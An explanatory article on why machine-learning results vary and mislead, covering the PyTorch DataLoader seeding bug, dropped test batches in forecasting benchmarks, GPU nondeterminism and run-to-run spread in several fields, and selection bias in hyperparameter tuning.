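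iacob, a user of the programming site Stack Overflow, posted a compact example in 2021. The dataset has nine items, and for each one the program draws two random numbers between 0 and 999. We can think of them as the position of a random crop. Three workers share the items, one at a time:

1. DataLoader forks the main process three times, so all three workers start with the same NumPy state.
2. Each worker takes one item and draws two numbers. All three get 891 and 674.
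3. Each worker's copy of the generator has now advanced by the same amount, so the next draws are identical too.

| Worker | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 891, 674 | 545, 977 | 880, 688 |
| 1 | 891, 674 | 545, 977 | 880, 688 |
| 2 | 891, 674 | 545, 977 | 880, 688 |

Nine items have received only three different crops. The repetition can continue in the next epoch, because DataLoader shuts down its workers at the end of each epoch and forks new ones from the main process. If nothing in the main process has used NumPy's generator since the last fork, its state has not changed, so the new workers begin again with 891 and 674.

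The loss of variety grows with the number of workers and the number of epochs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 epochs should involve five million separate draws. With four workers and this fault, there are only 12,500, because each worker handles a quarter of the images and all four use the same sequence of draws in every epoch. Shuffling reduces the repetition. The main process shuffles with PyTorch's generator, which does advance, so an image usually gets a different one of the 12,500 draws in the next epoch. Without shuffling, as in the forum thread *DataLoader workers generate the same random augmentations*, the network gets the same altered images every epoch.

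Tanel Pärnamaa made the fault widely known in April 2021, after it had affected his own work more than once. He downloaded over 100,000 GitHub repositories that import PyTorch and analysed their source code automatically. He kept only projects that defined their own dataset, used NumPy's random numbers with several workers, and had code simple enough for his program to analyse. Over 95% of these had the fault. That figure doesn't apply to PyTorch projects in general, because he had kept only projects that could have the fault, and he doesn't say how many those were. The affected projects he names include PyTorch's official tutorial on custom datasets, which cropped images at random, the published code of MelGAN, a model that generates audio, which varied the loudness of its training clips, and code from OpenAI and NVIDIA.

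Within days, the blog post *the quest for prng* (2021) replied that the behaviour is not a bug, because the documentation warned that workers could return identical random numbers from other libraries and explained how to seed those libraries. The warnings did exist, and maintainers had pointed users to them before. In May 2020 a user reported that a transformation in MONAI, a library for medical images, applied the same rotation angle to as many images as there were workers. According to a copy of the report on Lightrun, a maintainer called it a known issue and posted a fix. But if nearly every project that could make the mistake made it, including the official tutorial, the warnings were ineffective. *the quest for prng* itself concedes that the design did not match what users expected.

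PyTorch's developers changed the default in version 1.9, which PyTorch (2021) announced on 15 June 2021. The release notes compare versions 1.8.1 and 1.9.0 on a small dataset with two workers and a fixed seed. Eight draws over two epochs produced only two different numbers, 340 and 7512, in version 1.8.1, whereas all eight were different in version 1.9.0.

Python's random module and NumPy use the same algorithm, so giving both the same seed would give both the same sequence. If a program chose the crop with one and the brightness with the other, the two choices would be linked. A further PyTorch change, *Add generate_state for NumPy seeding*, therefore computes a separate seed for NumPy from the worker's number and a base seed. The developers note that other libraries also have their own random modules, which this change does not address.

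The fault can still occur in current code. In PyTorch 2.6, *worker.py* seeds three generators in each worker: PyTorch's, Python's and NumPy's global one. NumPy also lets programmers create separate Generator objects, which, according to PyTorch, need their own seeding. If a dataset creates such an object before the workers start, every worker gets a copy in the same state, as happened before 2021.

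Recent versions of PyTorch can also use threads instead of processes as workers. Threads share memory, so if they all draw from one global generator, the numbers are not duplicated, but timing determines which thread gets which number. The PyTorch 2.13 documentation describes a function that returns a separate generator for each thread, but this does not help code that keeps using NumPy's global generator.

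### Repeatable but weaker

It is much less clear how far the fault lowered anyone's scores. The blog post *Reassessing adversarial training with fixed data augmentation* tested this on CIFAR-10 a couple of months after Pärnamaa's post. Ordinary training reached 89.14% accuracy without augmentation, 94.72% with the faulty version and 94.62% with the repaired one, so the repair brought no gain. The same tests covered adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small changes designed to fool it. Accuracy on images altered in this way was 44.37% without augmentation, 51.40% with the faulty version and 51.88% with the repaired one, so the faulty version still gave over nine tenths of the benefit.

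The post reports three accuracies for networks trained against each of two types of alteration. All six rose after the repair, by between 0.08 and 0.51 points. The six figures appear to come from only two pairs of networks, so they are weaker evidence than six separate comparisons would be. The post allows that the gains may be due to chance, and notes that papers on this dataset report gains of about this size. Commenting on Pärnamaa's findings, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, had said that bugs in deep learning "silently make results slightly worse". The post's results are consistent with that but don't establish it. The effect may be larger where random numbers do more than vary the crops, as in the OpenAI code on Pärnamaa's list, which used them to corrupt the images from which an image generator learned.

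Rerunning the code would not have exposed the fault. With NumPy's seed fixed, a second run produces the same duplicated crops and, on a deterministic GPU, the same weights, bit for bit. A program can be bitwise deterministic and still be wrong. PyTorch's developers fixed the fault by deriving the workers' NumPy seeds from PyTorch's generator in the main process, but this made some programs less repeatable. An old program that seeds only NumPy now gets new augmentations on every run, instead of the same duplicated ones. A more useful check is to print the random numbers that each worker draws over two epochs, as the original poster did in the forum thread on identical augmentations.

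One early fix, proposed in an answer to iacob's question, gave each worker its own seed. The workers then produced different sequences, but iacob pointed out that each worker still repeated its sequence in every epoch.

The effect of a seed can also depend on the operating system. On Windows and macOS, PyTorch's DataLoader starts each worker as a fresh Python program instead of forking, so NumPy's random generator normally starts in an unpredictable state. Before PyTorch 1.9, the same repository could therefore give every worker the same augmentations on a Linux server and repeat them in each run, while on a Windows or macOS laptop the augmentations would vary across both workers and runs.

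Rerunning a baseline from before mid-2021 with its original library versions brings back the fault, although using the original versions is usually good practice. Installing current versions removes the fault, but the baseline is then not quite the one in the paper, and if only the new method's code has the fix, the comparison is biased. Searching the code can show whether the fault could affect it. The security company Trail of Bits published a rule for this search in *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* (2022), which uses a tool that searches source code for known patterns.

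### When the test loader drops the last batch

Data loaders can also distort the test score directly. Programs test a network in batches, and the number of test examples is rarely a multiple of the batch size. DataLoader's `drop_last` option discards the last batch if it is incomplete. This does little harm in training, because shuffling changes which examples are dropped in each epoch. But the test order is normally fixed, so the same examples are always left out of the score, and the batch size determines how many.

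Dropping the last test batch became a common fault in code for time-series forecasting, where a network predicts, for instance, the next 336 hourly readings of a sensor from the previous 512. In *TFB*, a benchmark for forecasting methods, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) name several well-known methods whose code did this. They demonstrate the effect on ETTh2, a standard dataset whose test series has 2,880 time steps. A forecast can start at 2,545 of these steps, so there are 2,545 test examples. The table shows how many examples the loader drops at each batch size, and the error that Qiu and colleagues measured for three methods (lower is better).

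| Batch size | Examples dropped | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

PatchTST's error falls by 17% from the top row of the table to the bottom. FEDformer does better at a batch size of 32, but PatchTST does better at 64. The comparison is even more misleading if the two methods use different batch sizes. PatchTST with a batch size of 512 appears to beat FEDformer with a batch size of 1 by a wide margin, although FEDformer is slightly better when both forecast every example.

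The effect is so large because the discarded examples are unusually hard. If the trained networks were the same in each row, PatchTST's average error on the last 113 examples would have been about 1.4, more than three times its average on the whole test set. Forecasting test examples are in time order, so the last batch always covers the end of the series. If the test set had been randomly ordered, dropping 113 of its 2,545 examples would probably have changed little.

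The option to discard the last batch was meant to prevent a weighting error. *XCTFormer* (2026), which proposes a newer forecasting method, explains that many older programs scored each batch and then averaged the scores equally. With a batch size of 32, the 17 examples in the last batch would count as much as 32 others, so each would have nearly twice its proper weight. Discarding them avoids this error but introduces a larger one. The better solution, which *XCTFormer* describes as more common in recent work, is to keep the last batch and weight each batch by its size.

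Batch size often depends on the hardware. *K²VAE* (2025), another forecasting paper, starts with batches of 32 and halves them, down to a minimum of 8, when the GPU runs out of memory. Dropping the last batch could then have made the test set depend on GPU memory, so the paper turns that option off for every baseline. The problem persists, though. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) audited sixteen official code repositories and lists the dropped batch and the amount of past data the network receives as two details that change results more than one might expect.

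A researcher who turns the option off for her own method can still make an unfair comparison if she copies the baseline's score from an older paper. Her method then has to forecast the hard end of the series, which the baseline's score leaves out, so the comparison is biased against her method.

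## How far apart are repeated runs of the same training code?

GPU noise makes repeated runs differ even when the data pipeline is fixed and every seed is set. In the standard image classifiers most often measured, it gives accuracy a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 to 0.7 percentage points, and varying the seeds as well usually adds little. The spread is far larger in reinforcement learning. In 3D reconstruction, it can be negligible or larger than many published gains, depending on the data. Most of these measurements date from 2018 to 2021 and apply to the networks and libraries of those years.

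### Image classifiers

The most precise figures come from Summers and Dinneen, who trained their 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 100 times for each source of noise while holding the others fixed. σ was 0.23 points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.23 when only the image alterations varied. It was still 0.22 when every seed was fixed and only cuDNN's noise remained, and 0.26 when everything varied at once.

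Four independent sources of this size would normally combine to about 0.47, the square root of the sum of their squares. The total is smaller here because any one of them is enough on its own to change the course of training, as the one-bit experiment showed, and the others then add little. Seeding a baseline but leaving its GPU operations non-deterministic therefore removes only a small part of the noise.

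A year earlier, Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, had trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, 50 times with the same seed and 50 times with different seeds. They report standard deviations of 0.01995 and 0.02699, a ratio of 74%, and conclude that GPU noise dominates the other sources. But the variances of independent sources add up and their standard deviations don't, so the ratio should be squared, which means the fixed-seed runs had about 55% of the variance of the different-seed runs. Removing the GPU noise would not reduce the variance by 55%, since the results of Summers and Dinneen suggest that the seeds alone would produce nearly as much. The ratio of standard deviations is also uncertain. If the scores are normally distributed, 50 runs of each kind are compatible with a ratio from about 56% to 98%.

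These two standard deviations are hard to interpret because Morin and Willetts give no unit. If 0.01995 is a fraction, it equals 2 percentage points, nine times what Summers and Dinneen found. If it is in percentage points, it equals two images out of 10,000, which seems far too few. Their standard deviations for the loss, 0.0030 and 0.0035, would be ordinary values for accuracy (0.30 and 0.35 points), so they may have swapped the two columns, though this is only a guess. The study is safer evidence for the ratio than for the size of the noise.

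The table compares three studies that state their units clearly. In the last column, both the seeds and the GPU operations vary. ImageNet is a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network and data | Study | Runs | Test images | σ, seed fixed (points) | σ, seed varied (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | Summers and Dinneen | 100 | 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Zhuang and colleagues | 10 | 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
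| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Zhuang and colleagues | 10 | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Zhuang and colleagues | 5 | 50,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | Pham and colleagues | 16 | 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | Pham and colleagues | 16 | 2,500 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

These values of σ are estimates. For normally distributed scores, their standard error is about 7% of σ with 100 runs, 24% with ten and 35% with five. This estimation error is probably why ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 appears noisier with a fixed seed than with varied ones.

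Pham and colleagues also report worst cases. They repeated each set of 16 runs with 11 combinations of library versions and reported the largest gap between the best and worst run in a set. For WideResNet with fixed seeds, that gap averaged a little over 2 points across the combinations and ranged from 1.6 to the reported 2.9.

Fixing the seed made a much bigger difference for some small, old networks. When Pham and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a classifier of handwritten digits, without fixing the seeds, the best of 16 runs reached 99.0% accuracy, but four hardly learned and finished below 20%. With fixed seeds, σ was 0.3 points. They blame the failures on unlucky initial weights. A fixed seed can also be unlucky, in which case training would presumably fail every time, and a researcher who tried only that seed would conclude that the method doesn't work.

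The spread between runs also depends on the network's design. Zhuang and colleagues trained a three-layer network with and without batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to keep training stable. With both kinds of noise present, adding batch normalisation reduced σ from 0.86 to 0.30 points. A new method that includes such a step may vary less between runs than its baseline, so a σ measured on one may not apply to the other.

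Pham and colleagues' results show that such spreads can reverse a comparison. Over 16 fixed-seed runs, ResNet-56 averaged 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and the smaller ResNet-38 averaged 90.3%. But the worst run of ResNet-56 reached only 90.4%, and the best run of ResNet-38 reached 91.4%. In this extreme case, someone who compared only those two runs would report a 1-point gain for the worse network. Assuming normally distributed scores, the reported effect size implies that comparing one run of each network would rank them in the wrong order about one time in nine.

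Training time varied even more than accuracy. Fixed-seed runs of ResNet-56 took between 2,986 and 7,324 seconds to reach their best validation accuracy. A claim that a new method trains twice as fast therefore also needs repeated runs if training time is measured this way.

In a 2020 survey of 901 researchers and practitioners by Pham and colleagues, 63% did not know that software and hardware could make fixed-seed runs differ, and another 20% were unsure. Only about one in ten expected accuracy to differ by 2 points or more. More experienced respondents were no more likely to know about this variation. Pham and colleagues also examined 225 leading-conference papers that trained and tested networks. Only about a fifth used repeated runs to measure the variation.

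### Same accuracy, different predictions

Repeated runs also disagree about individual images on ImageNet, as they did on CIFAR-10 with cuDNN noise. Zhuang and colleagues found nearly the same average accuracy with a fixed seed (76.60%) as with varied seeds and deterministic software (76.61%). But two networks trained from the same seed gave different answers on 14.68% of the test images, or more than 7,000 photographs, and two networks trained from different seeds did so on 14.89%.

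Summers and Dinneen also averaged the predictions of two networks that differed only through cuDNN noise, and accuracy rose by 1.76 points. Averaging would have gained nothing if both networks had made the same mistakes. When the networks differed in every source of noise, accuracy rose by 1.82 points.

Scores for a single class also vary much more than the overall score. Zhuang and colleagues found that σ for one class was up to 4 times the overall σ on CIFAR-10 and up to 23 times on CIFAR-100. In the WideResNet runs of Pham and colleagues, accuracy on camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, which is 8 to 19 correct answers on the 21 camels in the test set. Pham and colleagues argue that the small number of images cannot be the cause, because the other classes are about the same size. But that only means every class has a noisy score, and the gap for camels is the widest among 100 classes and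 many sets of runs.

Results can vary more between runs for some groups of people than for others. Zhuang and colleagues trained a network to recognise an attribute in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, and scored it separately for men, women, young people and old people. The error rates varied most for men and for old people, the groups with the fewest examples of the attribute. A paper that claims better accuracy on a rare class or a small group needs more repeated runs than one that reports only the overall score.

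### How much of the spread comes from the test set?

Keller Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* argues that most of the spread in accuracy across runs does not reflect real differences in quality. A test set is a sample of the images a network might be given. Two networks could be equally accurate on all such images and still score differently on the 10,000 in the sample, because they get different borderline images right.

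His evidence is that the errors in repeated runs are nearly independent. A run that misclassifies one difficult image is hardly more likely than other runs to misclassify another. When he split the test set into halves, a fully trained network that did unusually well on one half had little advantage on the other. A better network should have done well on both. Networks he trained only briefly did differ in quality.

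The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Let pᵢ be the proportion of runs that classify test image i correctly, and let n be the number of test images. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the accuracy is

σ² = (1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The chance that exactly one of two runs gets image i right is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Write d for the average of this over all the images, that is, the share of the test set that one run gets right and the other gets wrong. Then

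σ = √(d / 2n).

The disagreement figures above allow a rough check of the formula. Summers and Dinneen found that two runs gave different answers on 10.7% of 10,000 images when everything varied. d can't be larger than that, because some of those disagreements may be between two wrong answers, so the formula predicts a σ of at most 0.23 points. They measured 0.26, with a standard error of 0.02. With only cuDNN noise, the formula gives the same limit, and they measured 0.22. For the ImageNet runs of Zhuang and colleagues, it gives at most 0.12 points, and they measured between 0.05 and 0.10. The finite test set can therefore account for most of the spread in these experiments.

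It also explains much of the disagreement between studies. Pham and colleagues used three quarters of the standard test images for validation and kept only 2,500 for the final score. With a quarter of the images, this part of σ doubles. If their ResNet-56 runs disagreed about as often as those of Summers and Dinneen, the formula would give up to 0.46 points, close to the 0.5 to 0.6 in the table. A CIFAR-10 class has a tenth of the test images, so we would expect its σ to be about 3 times the overall one. A CIFAR-100 class has a hundredth, which gives a factor of 10. Zhuang and colleagues' factors of 4 and 23 are higher, but they are the largest over all classes.

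If Jordan is right, someone who trains a standard classifier once and deploys it needn't worry much that an unlucky seed made it worse overall. Searching for a lucky seed would also help little, because most of its advantage would disappear on new images.

But his argument does not make comparisons on a test set more reliable. A gain of 0.2 points with a σ of 0.23 is just as uncertain whether the noise comes from the network or from the sample of images. Testing both methods on the same images doesn't cancel the noise, because each run makes its own borderline errors. Averaging more runs or using a larger test set reduces the noise. If anything, the argument strengthens the case against reporting a single good run, since the part of its score due to luck doesn't predict performance on new data.

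It also concerns only the overall accuracy of well-trained classifiers. Models from two equally good runs may still give a particular patient different diagnoses. Some differences between runs are plainly real, such as the LeNet-5 runs that failed to learn, and there are more examples in reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, so its own actions determine the data it learns from. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied deep Q-learning, a method that learns to play video games from the pixels on the screen. They built a fully deterministic version for the game Breakout, then introduced one source of noise at a time and ran the training five times for each. They scored every trained network on the same 100 starting positions.

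| What varied between runs | Average final score | σ | σ as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| GPU operations only (seeds fixed) | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Choice of past examples to train on | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Random moves during training | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

In a version of the game that sometimes repeats the previous move at random, the average score was much lower, 29.0, with a σ of 10.9.

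The GPU row is the most surprising, because those five runs had the same initial weights and the same sequences of random numbers. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, rounding differences first changed a move after tens of thousands of steps. After that, the programs encountered different situations, learned different things and diverged further. Classifiers have less of this problem because every run trains on the same images.

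With five runs per row, the ranking of the noise sources is uncertain. Nagarajan and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in variance between the initial weights and the GPU operations, but only at the lenient 10% level. They could not show that the initial weights caused more noise than the random moves did.

The deterministic score of 146.7 is also higher than the average in each of the other rows. It is one outcome repeated five times, and it is about 1.3 standard deviations above the average of the runs that used the same seeds without deterministic operations, so here too the repeatable score is not typical.

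### Graph networks and language models

Runs can also differ in every weight and still produce nearly the same outputs, as 1,000 small graph networks did in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*. The networks sorted 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects using the citations between them. When the researchers trained such networks non-deterministically but ran inference deterministically, the outputs differed by only about four parts in a million on average. When only inference was non-deterministic, the differences were more than half as large. These networks were shallow and had little training. The paper gives no σ for accuracy, and σ can't be worked out from the number of distinct sets of weights.

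Summers and Dinneen also trained a small recurrent language model on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, 100 times per source of noise. Its perplexity was about 75.5, with a standard deviation of 0.20 when they varied only the initial weights and 0.18 when they varied all the seeds. They did not isolate GPU noise in this experiment. But changing one initial weight by a single bit produced about as much variation as a new seed, as it had with images, so GPU noise would probably have done the same.

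A σ of 0.20 in perplexity corresponds to about 0.003 in the loss. The 163-million-parameter model from *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) varied more, with a standard deviation of about 0.019 in the loss across three runs with different seeds, although three runs give only a rough estimate. A rerun with the same seed was identical, so its fixed-seed σ was apparently zero. Neither experiment measures the implementation noise in training a large language model on hundreds of GPUs. The results on smaller networks suggest that, where the operations are non-deterministic, this noise is about as large as the noise from changing the seed, but that is an extrapolation.

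### A worked case: 3D Gaussian Splatting

Measurements of noise can differ widely within one field, such as 3D Gaussian Splatting. Researchers in this field train a separate model for each scene, render it from viewpoints held out of training, and compare the rendered images with the real photographs. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB). An increase of 0.1 dB means about 2% less squared error.

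Watanabe and Konno trained SprintGS, their fast version of Gaussian Splatting, five times on each of 13 standard scenes. The average PSNR over the scenes was 27.38 dB, with a standard deviation of 0.01 dB. They attribute this variation to atomic additions but do not say whether they fixed the seed. The original Gaussian Splatting code sets its seeds to 0, so if SprintGS does the same, the 0.01 dB measures implementation noise alone.

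*Beyond Monoscopic Viewing* (Shivakumara, Eilertsen and Lundin Palmerius, 2026), a virtual reality study, found far more noise in scenes reconstructed from the few photographs an ordinary user might take. The researchers trained the original method five times with different seeds on three scenes, using a quarter or an eighth of the standard photographs. The standard deviation between runs for a scene averaged 0.37 dB and ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 dB.

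Averaging explains part of the gap between 0.01 and 0.37 dB. The SprintGS figure is for an average over 13 scenes, in which high and low scores partly cancel. If the scenes vary independently, a σ of 0.01 dB for the average corresponds to about 0.01 × √13, or 0.04 dB, for a typical scene, which is still only about a tenth of 0.37 dB.

The shortage of photographs probably explains much of the rest. When many cameras see a surface, the photographs largely determine where the Gaussians must go. With 28 photographs instead of a few hundred, parts of the scene appear in only one or two of them, and many arrangements of Gaussians fit equally well. Different runs settle on different arrangements, and the errors show up at viewpoints kept out of training. But fewer photographs did not always mean more noise. Going from a quarter of the photographs to an eighth raised σ from 0.15 to 0.72 for a bicycle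 scene but lowered it from 0.46 to 0.26 for a kitchen, which may be chance with five runs each. The studies also used different versions of the method, and the virtual-reality study certainly varied the seed, but nobody has separated the effects of these differences from the effect of having fewer photographs.

The σ of 0.01 dB is small enough to support fine comparisons on the standard benchmark. SprintGS scores 0.07 dB higher than FastGS, the method it builds on. With five runs of each and similar noise in both, the standard error of that difference is about 0.006 dB, so noise is very unlikely to explain it. When Watanabe and Konno removed the parts of SprintGS one at a time, only one removal changed PSNR by more than 0.01 dB, and they rightly treat the other parts as improvements in speed. SprintGS takes 80 seconds per scene instead of 172, with a σ of 0.3 seconds, so the gain in speed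 is clearly not noise.

Other papers discuss differences of similar size. *GRay* (Poirier-Ginter, Lalonde and Drettakis, 2026) renders Gaussians by ray tracing and reports tests of its design choices on the same 13 scenes. Merging duplicate Gaussians at the start lowers the score by 0.02 dB, halving the length of training lowers it by 0.04, and a rule that keeps the Gaussians small lowers it by 0.13. Removing unimportant Gaussians raises it by 0.05. If GRay's results vary as little between runs as SprintGS's, the difference between two single runs has a σ of about 0.014 dB, so the effect of merging duplicates could be noise but the others probably aren't.

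The choice of baseline matters more than noise here. Poirier-Ginter and colleagues report 27.10 dB for the original Gaussian Splatting method in their main comparison, where they run it with a faster optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters). With the regular optimiser, it reaches 27.28 dB. Watanabe and Konno got 27.27 dB for the original method on a different type of GPU. The two groups' results differ by 0.01 dB when the set-up is similar, while changing the optimiser moves the baseline by 0.18 dB.

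Comparisons need much more care when there are few photographs. Shivakumara and colleagues propose a better set of starting points for the Gaussians. On the 28 views they showed to volunteers, which cover seven scenes, their version had an average PSNR 0.77 dB above the baseline. Seed noise alone would give this average a standard error of roughly 0.2 dB, so the gain is probably real. But one scene improved by 3.5 dB, and without it the average gain is only about 0.3 dB. They call the variation between seeds marginal, which is fair for the overall average but not for single scenes, several of which differ by less than 1 dB.

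On their kitchen scene, with an eighth of the photographs, the baseline scores 23.08 dB in the main results and the new version scores 23.66, a gain of 0.58. But the baseline averaged 24.03 dB in the five repeated runs, which would put it 0.37 ahead of the new version. The baseline's 23.08 dB is more than three standard deviations below that average, so the two sets of runs may have differed in more than the seed. In five of the six cases that they repeated, the baseline's score in the main results is below its five-run average. Replacing the baseline's single scores with these averages would reduce the new version's mean gain over the six cases from about 1.6 to 1.2 dB.

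The same study tested seven limits on the number of extra starting points, from 25,000 to 1.6 million. PSNR varied without a clear trend. Its standard deviation across the limits was 0.14 dB for a living room and 0.17 dB for the kitchen, compared with 0.18 and 0.26 dB when only the baseline's seed changed. Shivakumara and colleagues ran each setting once, so they could not have known which limit was best. They kept 400,000 as a reasonable default and did not claim that it was the best value.

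## How does the noise bias hyperparameter tuning?

Most researchers tune less cautiously than Shivakumara and colleagues did, and keep whichever setting scores highest or use a search program that does so. Noise raises some scores and lowers others, but the highest score is usually one that noise has raised. On average, it therefore overstates how well that setting performs, even though every run is genuine.

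### The best of k equal settings

Suppose a researcher tries k settings that all have the same true average score μ. She runs each setting once, so each observed score is μ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. She then keeps the highest score, which is called best-of-k selection.

If two settings have the same expected score μ, the higher of their measured scores overstates performance by about 0.56σ on average. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average of the two scores is μ in expectation. Their difference is normal with standard deviation √2 × σ, so its absolute value averages √2 × σ × √(2/π), or 2σ/√π. Half of that is σ/√π, which is about 0.56σ.

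For larger k, let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z, and φ(z) the normal density. The best of k draws falls below z only if all of them do, which has probability Φ(z)ᵏ. The best score therefore averages μ + c_k σ, where

c_k = ∫ z × k φ(z) Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz.

The table gives its values and the resulting gain for σ = 0.22 points, the σ that Summers and Dinneen measured on CIFAR-10 with every seed fixed. The last column is the chance that the best of the k runs beats one run of an equally good baseline.

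| Settings tried (k) | Bias of the best score | Apparent gain if σ = 0.22 points | Chance of beating one baseline run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.12 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.26 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.34 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 0.41 | 95% |
| 200 | 2.75σ | 0.60 | 99.5% |

Ten useless variants of a baseline thus yield an apparent gain of 0.34 points on average, or 34 more correct answers on 10,000 test images. If the researcher reruns the winner with fresh noise, its new score averages μ, so the expected gain is zero. The last column doesn't depend on the scores being normally distributed. Each of k + 1 equally good runs is equally likely to come first, so the baseline wins only one time in k + 1.

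The bias grows slowly with the number of settings, but in direct proportion to σ. Trying 10 settings instead of 20 reduces the bias by only 18%, while averaging four runs of each setting halves it.

### When some settings really are better

Tuning is useful only if some settings are better than others, so suppose their true averages are normally distributed with standard deviation s. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) adapts a standard statistical result to this case. The winner's score exceeds the average setting's by c_k × √(s² + σ²). A fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of this advantage is real, and the rest is due to luck.

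With ten settings and σ = 0.22 points, the winner of a coarse search (s = 0.66) has an apparent advantage of 1.07 points, of which 0.96 is real. In a finer search (s = 0.22), the apparent advantage is 0.48 points, and only half of it is real. Noise therefore matters most late in tuning, when the researcher has discarded the bad settings and is choosing among similar ones.

Noise also makes her choose worse settings. Without noise, the finer search would find a setting 0.34 points above the average, but with noise it finds one only 0.24 points above. A baseline tuned with single runs is therefore weaker than it could have been, even if its reported score is too high.

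### Validation scores and test scores

Researchers usually guard against this bias by choosing settings on a validation set and reporting the best one's score on a separate test set. For a well-trained image classifier, this removes most of the bias, because Jordan's results imply that luck on the validation images mostly disappears on the test images. With a validation set of 5,000 images, σ would be about 0.31 points instead of the 0.22 measured on 10,000. The best of ten equally good settings would then have a validation score about 0.48 points too high, but its test score would be about right on average.

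The protection is weaker when some runs produce better networks than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed that sets some initial weights and the order of the data. The variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points expected from a benchmark of 1,000 questions. A researcher who selects the best of several such runs on validation data probably gets a model that really is better than the others, and this will raise its test score.

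That test score is a fair measure of the particular model if she releases it, but it is misleading as evidence that the model's settings are better, because the next model trained with them will be no better than average. She would need new training runs to remove the luck in producing a model, since a separate test set removes only the luck in measuring it.

Ordinary variance also remains when the test data are separate. *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (2026) selected search programs on validation data, then compared them on test runs and found an average advantage of 0.1188. When the same programs ran again with 32 fresh seeds, the advantage was 0.0044. Selection on the test results did not cause the drop, since the programs were selected on validation data. The original average was very uncertain because the comparison had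 only four repetitions, of which two were positive the first time and one was positive the second.

If the researcher chooses hyperparameters using the test set, the reported score contains the full bias. Readers cannot correct for it unless they know how many settings she tried, and papers may omit the ones that failed. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds on the same test set removes the luck of the first run, but not the advantage of a setting that happens to suit those particular images. To remove that advantage, she needs to test on new images.

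The same bias is less obvious when a program scores the network on the test set after every epoch and reports the best score, because the researcher may not think of this as tuning. Picking the best of 200 epochs still inflates the result, but less than picking the best of 200 independent runs would, because neighbouring epochs have similar scores.

### Why a fixed seed does not help

Giving every setting the same seed would remove the bias if each seed raised or lowered all settings' scores by the same amount. More generally, if the scores of different settings under one seed have correlation ρ, the bias shrinks to c_k σ √(1 − ρ), which is zero when ρ is 1.

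For deep networks, ρ is probably close to zero. Even a one-bit change to a single weight acts like a new seed, and a change in the learning rate or dropout rate is far larger. Each setting therefore gets its own draw of the noise, and the best of ten equally good settings still looks about 1.54σ too good.

A fixed seed can also hide the problem. If training is bitwise deterministic, rerunning the winning setting with the same seed reproduces its score exactly, including the part due to luck. The apparent gain of 0.34 points then appears in every rerun and disappears only when someone changes the seed, because the search has in effect found a setting that suits that seed.

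*LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language-model designs, shows that one seed can mislead even careful researchers. The researchers registered their predictions before the runs that tested them, so that no one could choose a hypothesis to fit the results. One prediction held at seed 42, but over three seeds the difference was only 0.0014 bits per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text), which was within the noise.

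People can exploit a deterministic score on purpose. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) describes ECDSA.Fail, a public contest in which participants improve a circuit. The test inputs depend on the submitted file, including a number that has no effect on the circuit. Participants could try many values of this number on their own computers and submit one that produced favourable inputs. Of 400 accepted submissions, 19 were improvements of this kind. Trying many seeds and reporting the best result is the same practice in machine learning, and it makes the seed one more hyperparameter.

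### How much does the outcome of a search vary?

Two researchers who tune the same baseline equally carefully may end up with different settings. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measures how much this matters on five tasks: classifying images, outlining objects in them, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune system molecule.

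They studied three common ways to search for hyperparameters. Random search tries random values, grid search tries evenly spaced ones, and Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next trial. Grid search involves no random numbers, but the choice of grid is arbitrary, so they shifted the grid's ranges slightly each time. For each method, they ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials and held the randomness of training fixed, so that differences in the outcome came from the search.

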